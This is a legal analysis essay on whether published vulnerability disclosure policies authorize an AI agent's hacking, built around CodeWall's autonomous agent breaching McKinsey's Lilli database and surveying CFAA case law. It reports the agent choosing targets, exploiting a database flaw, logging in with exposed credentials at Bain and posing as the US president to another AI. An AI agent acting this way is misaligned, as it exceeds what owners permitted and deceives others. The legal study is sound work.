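# When a Published Policy Authorizes an AI Agent to Act

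## The McKinsey case and the terms needed to judge it

Many organizations publish rules for what outsiders may do to the organizations' computers. A disclosure policy explains how outsiders may look for and report security flaws. Terms of service set the rules for using a website. A safe harbor protects people from legal action if they follow stated conditions. Lawyers and security teams wrote these texts for human readers, but AI agents (software systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions on computers with little human direction) now read them too and can use them to choose targets. The legal questions are whether such a text can authorize an agent's actions on a computer and, if it cannot, who is legally responsible for them. The law does not settle the ethical question of whether an organization that publishes such a policy has consented to those actions.

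### The break-in

On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. McKinsey built Lilli for its roughly 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's past research and work on client projects. The agent started with no password and no inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, within two hours it had read and write access to the entire production database, the live one employees rely on. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the run cost $20 in model usage.

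The method relied on a decades-old type of flaw in how one part of the platform passed text to the database. That part, like some others, answered requests without requiring a login. CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on March 1. McKinsey's security chief replied on March 2 and asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the open access points the same day. CodeWall published its account on March 9.

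That account lists 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files, 3.68 million pieces of the research library that Lilli draws on, and 46.5 million messages from employees' chats. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how the chatbot answers, so an intruder with write access could have changed the advice consultants received. CodeWall does not report that its agent changed anything. It describes the testing as "verification-only" and limited to what was needed to confirm each flaw and show its impact.

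How much the agent actually took is unclear. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) finds the vulnerability credible but complains that CodeWall does not distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof that would separate the three. In the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says that the firm stored the files themselves elsewhere and that they were "never at risk". By that account, the agent got only a list of file names. CodeWall told the newspaper that the agent had, on its own, stopped trying to open files once it discovered the problem.

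In its public reply, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This denial covers clients' information but not employees' records or internal messages. CodeWall reported that the database returned live data, including a real employee identifier. Both companies may therefore be telling the truth, and the agent probably did read at least some real data.

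When The Stack asked Price whether an unsolicited test might get him into legal trouble, he answered that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines." He added that CodeWall had asked for safe harbor when it reported the flaw, and that McKinsey's team had corrected a draft of the blog post and agreed on the publication date. The request for safe harbor is slightly at odds with the claim of explicit authorization, though it may have been routine caution. In its statement, McKinsey called CodeWall "a security researcher" and neither accepted nor rejected the claim of authorization.

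Outside observers have given conflicting accounts of whether the hack was authorized. The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1412*, classifies it as "unauthorized access." *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that it "was part of" McKinsey's disclosure program. *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* (The Decoder) calls it debatable whether the policy covered reading a production database full of real user records. None of these outlets offers a legal analysis, so their descriptions are weak evidence of whether the access was authorized, but they show how easily informed people can disagree about what a policy permits.

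### What a stranger has to go on

People usually get permission to attack a company's computers by being hired to do it. In a penetration test, as Fortune (2026) describes it, outside security experts try to break into a company's systems at the company's request. McKinsey engages a third party to run such tests on its applications and networks, according to its *Information Security Program Overview* (2025). The tester has a contract with the system owner (the organization whose computers are at issue) and can ask whether a particular database is off limits. CodeWall had no such contract and relied on a published policy addressed to everybody.

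It relied on a disclosure policy, which companies also call a vulnerability disclosure program or a responsible disclosure policy. McKinsey runs its program through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each organization publishes its own policy and conditions, so being on the platform does not by itself establish what a tester may do. Digital Health Insights says McKinsey's program invites testers to probe "designated" systems and report what they find, with the option to publish after a fix is released.

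The word "designated" refers to the policy's scope, meaning the systems, methods and data it covers. Some organizations define scope tightly. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, lists three groups of web addresses, excludes every service not on the list, and tells testers to stop and notify the agency as soon as they find nonpublic data. Others use the same kind of document for a much smaller purpose. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security company NCC Group asks people to report flaws they have found but warns that the policy is "not an invitation to actively scan" its systems. A search for organizations with disclosure policies would return both.

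A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for reports. The database company MongoDB, for instance, offers rewards through HackerOne for valid reports of flaws in its products. The payment gives people a reason to look for flaws, but they still have to read the policy to learn which systems they may test and how.

Terms of service are the general rules that a website's owner sets for everyone who uses the site. They are usually framed as a contract, and they often forbid probing for weaknesses or using automated tools. A tester can therefore comply fully with a company's disclosure policy and still break its terms of service, so careful drafters include a waiver of the conflicting clauses.

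Google's *Creating Your VDP*, a guide for organizations setting up a program, explains that safe harbor language helps assure researchers that they will not face legal action if they act in good faith and follow all the guidelines. The conditions can be demanding. The textbook publisher McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* promises not to pursue researchers who follow its rules, but those rules require them to stop at once if they encounter personal information, use only their own accounts, and tell only McGraw Hill what they found, so a researcher who publishes loses the protection. The consulting firm BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* excludes third-party systems and data from its safe harbor.

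Safe harbors also differ in what the system owner promises. The owner can state that testing within the rules is authorized, which bears directly on whether the testing is lawful. Or the owner can make only a non-pursuit promise, which is a promise not to sue or report the researcher. This weaker promise may stop the owner from suing, but it does not by itself make the access authorized, and it cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose data was on the same machine.

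### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Authorization matters so much because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, the main US anti-hacking statute, which carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert on break-ins by AI models, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) identify the provisions most likely to matter in such cases.

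Section 1030(a)(2) is the basic trespass offense. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or by exceeding their authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer," a term that covers practically any machine connected to the internet. Reading the information is enough, even if the person copies nothing and causes no damage. A first offense is normally a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which matters for a company that publishes its break-ins partly to attract customers.

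Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, which under the statute means corrupting information, software or a computer system, or making any of them less available. It contains three offenses, graded by state of mind:

- Under (a)(5)(A), a person knowingly transmits a program, code or command and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization.
- Under (a)(5)(B), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and as a result recklessly causes damage.
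- Under (a)(5)(C), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and as a result causes damage and loss. The prosecutor does not have to prove any state of mind about the harm itself.

If CodeWall's description is right and its agent altered nothing, (a)(2) fits the McKinsey facts far better than (a)(5). That would not be true if the agent had rewritten even one system prompt.

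Under Section 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue if they also show one of several listed kinds of harm, most often losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion and investigating it, so a bill from a forensics firm like the one McKinsey brought in could meet the threshold even if the intruder broke nothing.

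All of these offenses involve some form of the phrase "without authorization", which the statute does not define, so its meaning depends on case law. The prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove that authorization was missing; it is not a defense that the accused must raise. Liability can therefore depend on a web page that a company's security team may have adapted from a template. There was no trespass under (a)(2) if the page authorized the access and the tester stayed within that permission, but good intentions do not make up for missing permission.

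The other element that an AI agent complicates is intent. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes the intrusion. Prosecutors now have more reason to test the question, because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI, specifically including AI agents, to access or damage computers illegally. The order came three months after the McKinsey break-in and changes enforcement priorities, not the elements of the offenses. British law may also apply. CodeWall is a London company, as SC Media UK reports in *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime.

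### From the policy to the act

CodeWall presented it as a "fun fact" that its agent had "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Several news reports shortened this to a machine choosing its own victim, which leaves out people who appear in the fuller record. Four separate things connected McKinsey's policy to the contents of its database: what the system owner wrote, what the operator asked for, what the agent chose, and what the agent did. The operator is the person or organization that sets an agent running and gives it its goal. Different people control these four things, and permission can fail at any of them.

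McKinsey wrote the policy before anyone at CodeWall had Lilli in mind. Whether the policy covered Lilli's production database is a separate dispute. Kiledjian found that neither CodeWall's post nor independent reporting confirmed that it did.

The "fun fact" leaves out what the operator asked for. Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to identify high-profile organizations with public disclosure guidelines, along with a few other parameters. So a person decided that having a policy would make a company eligible. CodeWall also told the Financial Times that it focuses on companies with published guidelines for ethical hackers, which makes this look like a standing business rule rather than something the software discovered. As Price described it, the rule concerns whether a policy exists, not what it permits. CodeWall says that the agent cited the policy "to keep within guardrails,"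 but it doesn't describe the agent or Price checking whether Lilli was on the list of systems in scope.

The agent therefore chose from a category that Price had defined. Its choice was arguably not final, because CodeWall's post says, "So we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it." According to the Financial Times, Price was CodeWall's only employee at the time, so "we" very likely means Price. However, Digital Health Insights cites an interview in which Price said that the operation ran autonomously from target selection through to the final report. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the human decision was only to let the agent continue. The difference matters a good deal because a person who approves a named target, rather than merely starting a search, has made a decision about that company.

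People's role in choosing the target is clearer in the two break-ins that followed. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the company fed the response to its McKinsey publication back into the agent and asked who was likely to have the same problems. The agent flagged BCG, and CodeWall "agreed with the assessment" before launching it. In CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the people first had a theory that the third big consulting firm would also be vulnerable, then the agent agreed and they launched it. CodeWall said it was acting under BCG's own disclosure guidelines, but for Bain it cited only "responsible disclosure guidelines" and mentioned no policy that Bain had published.

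The operator does much less after the launch. CodeWall says that no human was in the loop during the McKinsey run. If so, the agent chose each step itself, including combining two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. At Bain, the agent found a username and password in a file that the website served to every visitor, and used them to log in. A system owner could easily be content with the finding but object to the login. Price himself has been surprised by what his agent does. In a test on the hiring startup Jack & Jill, described in a press article reposted on longform.social, the agent gave itself a voice and talked to the startup's AI voice agents, at one point posing as the US president. Price called this "unexpected and a bit surreal." It is also unclear why the agent showed restraint at McKinsey. CodeWall says that the agent stopped trying to open files by itself once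 it had found the security problems, but has not explained whether Price had told it to stop there, whether it had taken the limit from McKinsey's policy, or whether it simply happened to stop.

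## How courts have decided what counts as authorization since Van Buren

Whether CodeWall's agent trespassed at McKinsey depends on the words "without authorization", which judges and lawyers have read in two ways. Under the barrier test, access is unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical obstacle such as a password. Under the written-rule test, access is also unauthorized when the system's owner has forbidden it in writing, such as in terms of service, a workplace policy or a letter telling one visitor to stay away. Suppose a shop's website loads in any browser, but its terms of use forbid automated visits. An AI agent that opens the page breaks those terms, but the visit could be a federal crime only under the written-rule test.

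Supporters of the barrier test worry mostly about who gets to write criminal law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that a broad reading would let companies veto how the public uses information the companies themselves put on the open web. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) adds that journalists and researchers can often study large platforms only with automated tools, and would risk prosecution for using them. The written-rule side argues that a property owner who lets people in for one purpose has not let them in for every purpose, and that a clear written "keep out" gives a visitor as much notice as a password prompt does.

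Courts have mostly moved toward the barrier test, but the questions they left undecided matter a good deal to anyone who relies on a disclosure policy.

### Van Buren and the gates

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo reported the request to the sheriff's office, and in a sting the FBI had Albo offer him about $5,000 for a license plate search in the state law enforcement database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although he knew his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

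The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The CFAA defines exceeding authorized access as using authorized access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain", and much of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion is about the word "so". She read it as referring to the one manner of obtaining information stated earlier in the definition, which is using a computer that the person may access. On that reading, a worker violates the statute by taking a file from a folder that is off limits to them, but not by taking a file for a bad reason from a folder their login opens. Van Buren's login gave him access to the license plate records, so his motive did not matter.

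Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. She applied the same question to outsiders who have no access and to insiders who go beyond theirs. She said the government's reading would criminalize employees who read the news on a work computer against company rules, and people who embellish a dating profile against a website's terms. It would also make guilt depend on how a rule was worded. One police department might forbid officers to use the database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes. On the government's theory, the same search would be a crime only in the first department, because only its rule is worded as a limit on access.

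This reasoning resembles the barrier test. The Court required a gate, but in footnote 8 the majority declined to decide whether the inquiry "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also covers limits in contracts and policies. In footnote 9 it leaned toward technological limits by linking authorization to authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials get the user past the gate.

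Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a code-based approach, wrote in Lawfare that he was "a bit bummed" not to get a clearer answer. EFF found footnote 8 odd given the direction of the rest of the opinion, and repeated Kerr's suggestion that Barrett may have needed it to keep six votes. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* distinguishes insiders from outsiders. It reasons that an employer can bind its staff by contract, but outsiders, who have agreed to nothing, will probably be liable only if they bypass a technical barrier. This reading is sensible, but it does not quite fit the security tester, an outsider who has read the owner's terms and claims to rely on them.

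Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent fully defends the written-rule position. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently. He cited the usual rule for land, which protects a visitor with conditional consent only while the visitor keeps to the condition. A neighbor who may draw water from a spring for his own use becomes a trespasser if he enters to draw it for somebody else. Lower courts have to follow the majority, but people who draft disclosure policies write them much as Thomas describes consent, as a permission with a list of conditions.

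### A warning letter, terms of service and a public page

*Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, involved a website owner that revoked permission in writing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided it five years before *Van Buren*. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social networking accounts in one place. In December 2008 it offered its users prizes for recruiting friends. When a user clicked a button reading "Yes, I do!", Power's software used that person's Facebook account to create an event, photo or status update promoting Power. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and then blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Power switched addresses and kept going until late January.

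The court held that Power's access became "without authorization" when it received the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that consent from Facebook's users was enough. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but turns up at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has banned him, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

The court drew two rules from its earlier cases. A person can violate the CFAA by entering with no permission, or after the owner has explicitly revoked it. Breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", is not a violation. Unlike terms of use, the letter notified a particular company, and the evidence that Power had understood it was overwhelming. One executive acknowledged in an email that Power was engaged in "prohibited activities", and others discussed how to get around the block. The judges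 noted that evading an IP block would not have been enough by itself, because a blocked user may not notice the block or may assume that a roommate caused it. According to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), the trial court on remand awarded Facebook almost $80,000 for the period after the letter, and the appeals court affirmed the award in 2019.

Both sides can draw support from *Power Ventures*, because Facebook's words changed the legal position but its member accounts were already behind passwords. The court left open what happens when terms of use contain a boilerplate clause that automatically ends a user's permission upon any violation. Disclosure policies that withdraw protection from anyone who breaks a condition raise much the same problem. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* reports that in March 2026 a California judge relied on the decision in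 *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first case to apply it to an AI agent. That preliminary ruling was then appealed.

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned only violations of terms of service. A group of academics planned to give employment websites false information, which the sites' terms prohibited, to test whether the sites discriminate by race and gender. They sued before starting because they feared prosecution. Judge John Bates held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported. He therefore did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protected the research.

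In *Sandvig*, Judge Bates required an "authentication gate", which the law firm ZwillGen says covers a password, a login credential, a payment requirement or something similar. According to *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Bates reasoned that terms of service give poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, dense and subject to change. He also reasoned that enforcing them with prison would turn each webmaster into "his own legislature". The post points out that Bates still let private companies decide what access is criminal, provided they used a gate. *Sandvig* is a trial court decision, so other courts can disagree with it, but *Van Buren* went in the same direction a year later.

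The Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) took the barrier idea further than any other case. hiQ used automated software to collect data from public LinkedIn profiles, a practice known as scraping, and sold employers analyses of their workers' skills and of who might be about to quit. In May 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that kept its access open during the case. LinkedIn argued that any scraping after the letter was "without authorization", as Power's had been.

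The court answered by sorting computers into three kinds:

- computers open to the general public, where nobody needs permission
- computers for which authorization is required and the owner has given it
- computers for which authorization is required and the owner has not given it

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit treated public profiles as open to everyone. It reasoned that "authorization" is "an affirmative notion" and makes sense only where access is normally restricted. If a shopping mall open to everyone turns one person away, people would say the mall has banned him, not that he lacks authorization. In *Van Buren*'s terms, a public webpage has no gate to raise or lower. Power had lost its case against Facebook because it collected data from behind a login, whereas anyone with a browser could see the data hiQ collected.

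The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction in this decision, and it found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" and that its reading of the statute was "likely" right. The judges also noted that a server hosting a public website can contain areas that require authorization, and that entering those without it would violate the CFAA. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as establishing that logged-out access cannot be "without authorization".

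hiQ then lost on contract. In an order dated October 27, 2022, the trial court concluded that LinkedIn's User Agreement clearly and enforceably prohibited scraping and fake accounts. The ruling was mixed, as Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, explains, because the judge found a breach but left most of the main questions for trial. The trial never took place. hiQ had gone out of business, and in the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access to LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. The court approved the deal on December 8, according to Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*.

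hiQ also conceded in that document that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability, based partly on hiQ's use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. A defunct company had little reason to fight over the wording, so the concession says little about the law. The contract ruling is more useful. It means that written rules which probably cannot make a visit to a public page criminal can still make it expensive.

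Later scraping decisions have kept the distinction between open pages and pages behind a login. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), another contract case, a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not cover scraping by a company that was not logged in. Pattison and colleagues cite the case for the boundary between public and private data. In *Ryanair v. Booking.com*, a Delaware jury found in 2024 that Booking.com had violated the CFAA over access to a part of Ryanair's website behind a login. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 in losses that a civil claim requires.

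### Words that forbid and words that permit

In most of these cases, people could already get in without breaking anything, and the dispute was whether the owner's words made it unlawful to do so. CodeWall instead says that McKinsey's disclosure policy made lawful something that would otherwise be a break-in. A ruling that terms of service cannot make an open page off-limits does not settle whether a disclosure policy can authorize access to a closed database.

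The *hiQ* categories leave room for such a policy, because entering a closed computer becomes lawful once the owner has authorized it, but the court did not explain how an owner does that. Footnote 9 of *Van Buren* can't mean that only working credentials count, because then a penetration tester who breaks in without a password, under a signed contract with the owner, would be committing a crime. The Ninth Circuit has equated "without authorization" with "without permission", and in *hiQ* it quoted a dictionary that defines authorization as official permission. So even under the barrier test, written or spoken permission from the right person should be enough to authorize access that the software blocks. It remains uncertain whether a general notice addressed to everybody is enough, and how much access it would authorize.

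Courts' reasons for distrusting written prohibitions apply less strongly to written permissions. Bates worried that people would commit crimes by breaking rules they had never read, but someone who relies on a permission has normally read it, or at least had software read it. He also worried about private companies creating crimes, whereas a company that invites testing only narrows what counts as criminal, as any owner does by letting someone in. The *hiQ* judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused. That rule helps a tester less than it might seem to, because the doubt in a disclosure policy case is often about what the company meant by its policy rather than what Congress meant by the statute.

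*Van Buren* also leaves unclear whether breaking a policy's conditions makes access unauthorized. A list of systems in scope works like a set of gates, opening some areas and closing others. But policies also require testers to act in good faith, to stop when they see personal data, and to report only to the owner. These conditions resemble the Georgia police department's rule about purpose, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as a limit on access. An operator could argue that once a policy has opened a system, a tester who ignores a condition breaks the policy but not the law. The owner would reply that Van Buren had a login from his employer, while the tester has only the policy and must take it as a whole. The owner's reply seems stronger, because without the policy the tester is an outside hacker. None of these courts had to choose between the two arguments.

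hiQ did test whether ordinary terms of service can grant permission. LinkedIn's User Agreement told members that when they share information, "others can see, copy and use that information." According to Metaverse Law's *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ argued that this and similar language gave people a right to scrape public profiles. The trial court nevertheless found the agreement's ban on scraping unambiguous. A loose permissive sentence therefore did not help hiQ against a specific prohibition in the same document, which is a warning to anyone whose AI agent searches a long text for a line that seems to say yes.

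Much depends on what the owner wrote. *Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Schott and Saini, 2024) reproduces two contrasting examples. General Motors states in its disclosure policy that it considers testing consistent with the policy to be "authorized" conduct under the CFAA, which is hard to read as anything but permission. The terms of use of Boston's transit authority forbid people to use its online platform to look for vulnerabilities. Most terms of service permit visitors to do something, such as browse, buy or post, but permission to buy from a site does not extend to attacking its checkout page.

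An owner's behavior can matter too. Starting in October 2015, LinkedIn sent representatives to hiQ's conferences, where hiQ discussed its use of outside data, but LinkedIn did not object until 2017. Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) reports that the trial judge left unresolved whether LinkedIn had waived its right to complain or was barred by its own conduct. Power had likewise inferred its early permission, which Facebook had not put in writing. But an owner can end this kind of permission with a letter.

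A robots.txt file is an even weaker source of permission. A website publishes this short text file at a standard address, with "Allow" and "Disallow" lines showing which parts of the site automated programs may fetch. Pattison and colleagues describe compliance as voluntary and write that most scrapers still follow the file, but some early AI agents disregarded it. The 2022 technical standard for the format states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

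A "Disallow" line blocks nobody, so it fails the barrier test. Under the written-rule test it would count as some notice, though far less direct than Facebook's letter to Power, and it may be evidence that an operator knew the owner's wishes. An "Allow" line means the owner does not mind programs fetching certain pages, which are usually open anyway. The format has no way to express consent to security testing, so an AI agent that treated "Allow" as permission to probe a server for flaws would be misreading the line.

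### Three ways into the same company

Suppose a company has a public page of job openings, a customer portal behind a login, and a public search box that queries a database. An operator sends an AI agent to all three.

Under *hiQ*, reading the job page probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even if the terms of service and the robots.txt file both prohibit automated visits. The operator therefore doesn't need a disclosure policy to comply with the CFAA here. The company might still have a contract claim if the operator had agreed to the terms.

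Suppose a customer has given the agent her password to the portal and asked it to check an order. The password works, so the access would be authorized under a simple barrier test. *Power Ventures* suggests that her consent gives the operator at least arguable permission at first, but that the company can withdraw it by telling the operator directly to stop. After that, the operator needs the company's permission as well as hers, even though the password still works. Without a customer's consent, the operator's position is much worse. In *Nosal II* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had already held that a former employee acted without authorization when he used current employees' logins. The credentials CodeWall's agent found at Bain were badly protected, but that does not mean their owner had agreed to the login.

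The search box is the hard case. Suppose the agent types text that the database runs as a command, and the database returns customer records that the company never meant to show anyone. The agent didn't have to enter a password, but no ordinary visitor would think that a product search box gives access to every customer's file.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Auernheimer*. In June 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler wrote a program called the "Account Slurper" to collect the email addresses of people who used iPads on AT&T's network, according to Wigenton (2012), *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer*. To save customers typing, AT&T's website filled in a customer's email address on the login page whenever the web address contained that customer's iPad identification number, according to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Andrew Auernheimer*. Spitler discovered that changing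 the number brought up someone else's email address, and the program automated the guessing. Neither man needed a password, and AT&T's server responded to each request as AT&T had set it up to do.

Judge Susan Wigenton refused to dismiss the charges, and a jury convicted Auernheimer. In April 2014 the federal appeals court for New Jersey threw out the conviction, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, as Cyberlaw Clinic's *Third Circuit Vacates Andrew Auernheimer’s CFAA Conviction* (2014) explains. In a skeptical footnote, quoted on Corey Varma's website, the judges observed that the program had only collected what AT&T "unintentionally published" and that prosecutors had offered no evidence that it ever breached a "password gate or other code-based barrier". *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation* (2014) takes this as a sign that the court favored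 a narrow reading of the CFAA. That seems fair, but the footnote was about a state law with similar wording and did not decide the point.

An operator who reached the database through the search box could use Auernheimer's argument. The company put an interface on the open internet without requiring a login, and its server responded to the queries. If "unintentionally published" information is open to all, then perhaps a database that anyone can query is too. Barrier theorists who want a clear rule have some reason to accept that result, since the company could have avoided the problem by requiring a password.

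The comparison with AT&T fails, though, because the agent's command makes the database do something it was not built to do for any visitor. AT&T's page was built to return an email address to anyone who supplied a number, and the program supplied many numbers. A database normally takes commands only from the company's own application, which has its own credentials, and the flaw lets a stranger use the application's access. On that view, there is a gate behind the search box, and the agent has gone around it. The federal appeals court in New York reached a similar conclusion in 1991 in *United States v. Morris*, where it treated using flaws in programs for something other than the programs' intended function as unauthorized access.

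*hiQ* also offers some support for this view. The judges quoted a congressional report on a related privacy statute, which says people may reasonably treat a communication as public if they encounter no "warnings, encryptions, password requests, or other indicia of intended privacy." Someone who has to disguise a command as a search term has good reason to know that the records are private. The report also lists warnings alongside passwords, which weighs against the view that only technical barriers count.

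In CodeWall's account, parts of Lilli needed no login, like AT&T's page, but the agent reached the database through a flaw like the one in the search box. A court could plausibly treat the unprotected requests as lawful and the use of the flaw as a trespass. CodeWall would then need McKinsey's policy to have authorized exploiting the flaw, because the missing login would not excuse it.

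## The case for reading a disclosure policy as permission

A published policy can give CodeWall the authorization it needs. Authorization normally has to come from the system owner, and some owners state publicly that testing within their rules is authorized. A tester who follows those rules has much the same permission as a hired penetration tester, but without a signed contract. The argument is strong when the owner has used the full standard wording. It also applies to people who test through an AI agent, although showing this takes a few more steps.

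### What a full safe harbor grants

Owners rarely have to write the wording themselves. The nonprofit disclose.io sets four requirements for a "full safe harbor" in *dioterms*, its collection of free policy templates. The policy must authorize testing under anti-hacking laws, exempt it from anti-circumvention laws, exempt it from the owner's terms of service, and acknowledge the tester's good faith. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies can adopt for their HackerOne programs, covers most of the same points in a few paragraphs.

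The case centers on the word "authorized." HackerOne's text reads, "We consider Good Faith Security Research to be authorized activity." GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses the same word and names the laws it has in mind, including the CFAA and California's computer crime statute. The verb "consider" can grant permission, just as a homeowner gives permission by telling a neighbor, "I consider you free to use the pool." A company has no power to decide what a federal statute means, but the statute's application depends on whether the tester had permission, which is a fact the owner creates by granting it.

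HackerOne defines good-faith research as accessing a computer "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. A startup that tests partly for publicity might not meet the "solely" requirement. However, HackerOne's business includes bounties, so it can hardly regard every profit motive as bad faith, and the example it gives of bad faith is extortion.

The anti-circumvention clause covers claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is usually copyrighted, so a tester who bypasses such a measure could face a DMCA claim even if no CFAA claim is available. GitHub waives the DMCA claim for the applications in its program. HackerOne's version of the clause promises no legal action for "bypassing technological measures we use to protect the applications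 in scope."

That promise also helps under the CFAA. An owner who promises not to sue over bypassed protections evidently expects testers to bypass some of them, so it would struggle to argue later that the policy covered only pages anyone could open. The agent that runs a database command through a search box is doing the kind of testing such a policy invites, provided the system is in scope and the agent stops once it has confirmed the flaw.

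The waiver of terms of service fixes an old drafting problem. Amit Elazari, a lawyer who helped found disclose.io, read hundreds of program terms and reported in 2018 that companies usually described the technical scope clearly but often neglected the legal scope of authorization, so their terms of service could still forbid the testing. HackerOne's text waives any restriction that conflicts with its good-faith standard, and disclose.io's model policy adds that the policy overrides inconsistent terms. The waiver covers only research, so it does not let an AI agent scrape the same site for sales leads.

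The standard policy templates differ on honest mistakes. disclose.io's main template authorizes research done under the policy, but for "accidental, good-faith violations" it adds only a promise not to sue. An AI agent that strayed onto an excluded server might therefore be protected from a lawsuit by the owner but still have entered without authorization. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for other federal agencies, research is authorized if the tester makes "a good faith effort to comply." That seems to cover honest mistakes, although the same template does not authorize testing of unlisted services. An operator who gave the agent the list of permitted systems, and can show that it misread one entry, has a much better claim to good faith than one who never supplied the list.

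### How the wording became official advice

The US military was an early and unlikely adopter of bug bounties. In Fisher (2021), *Drive It Like You Stole It*, an oral history of bug bounties, a Pentagon security official recalls that when he asked his lawyers about a bounty, they called it a "horrible idea." The Defense Department went ahead anyway and launched Hack the Pentagon in 2016. Lisa Wiswell Coe, who managed the program, describes a bounty as a legal mechanism that gives people "authorization to do something that is otherwise a felony." The department added its standing disclosure policy late, because somebody asked what would happen if a hacker found a flaw outside the bounty's narrow scope. One official estimated that the policy had brought in close to 25,000 reports by 2021.

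In July 2017 the Justice Department, which prosecutes CFAA cases, published *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems*. It suggests that owners state that they consider conduct consistent with their policy "authorized" under the CFAA, and General Motors and GitHub both use close versions of that statement. According to the framework, a policy that clearly describes authorized conduct substantially reduces the likelihood that the conduct will result in a civil or criminal violation. This supports reading the policy as permission, because a mere promise not to complain could reduce lawsuits and police reports but not violations.

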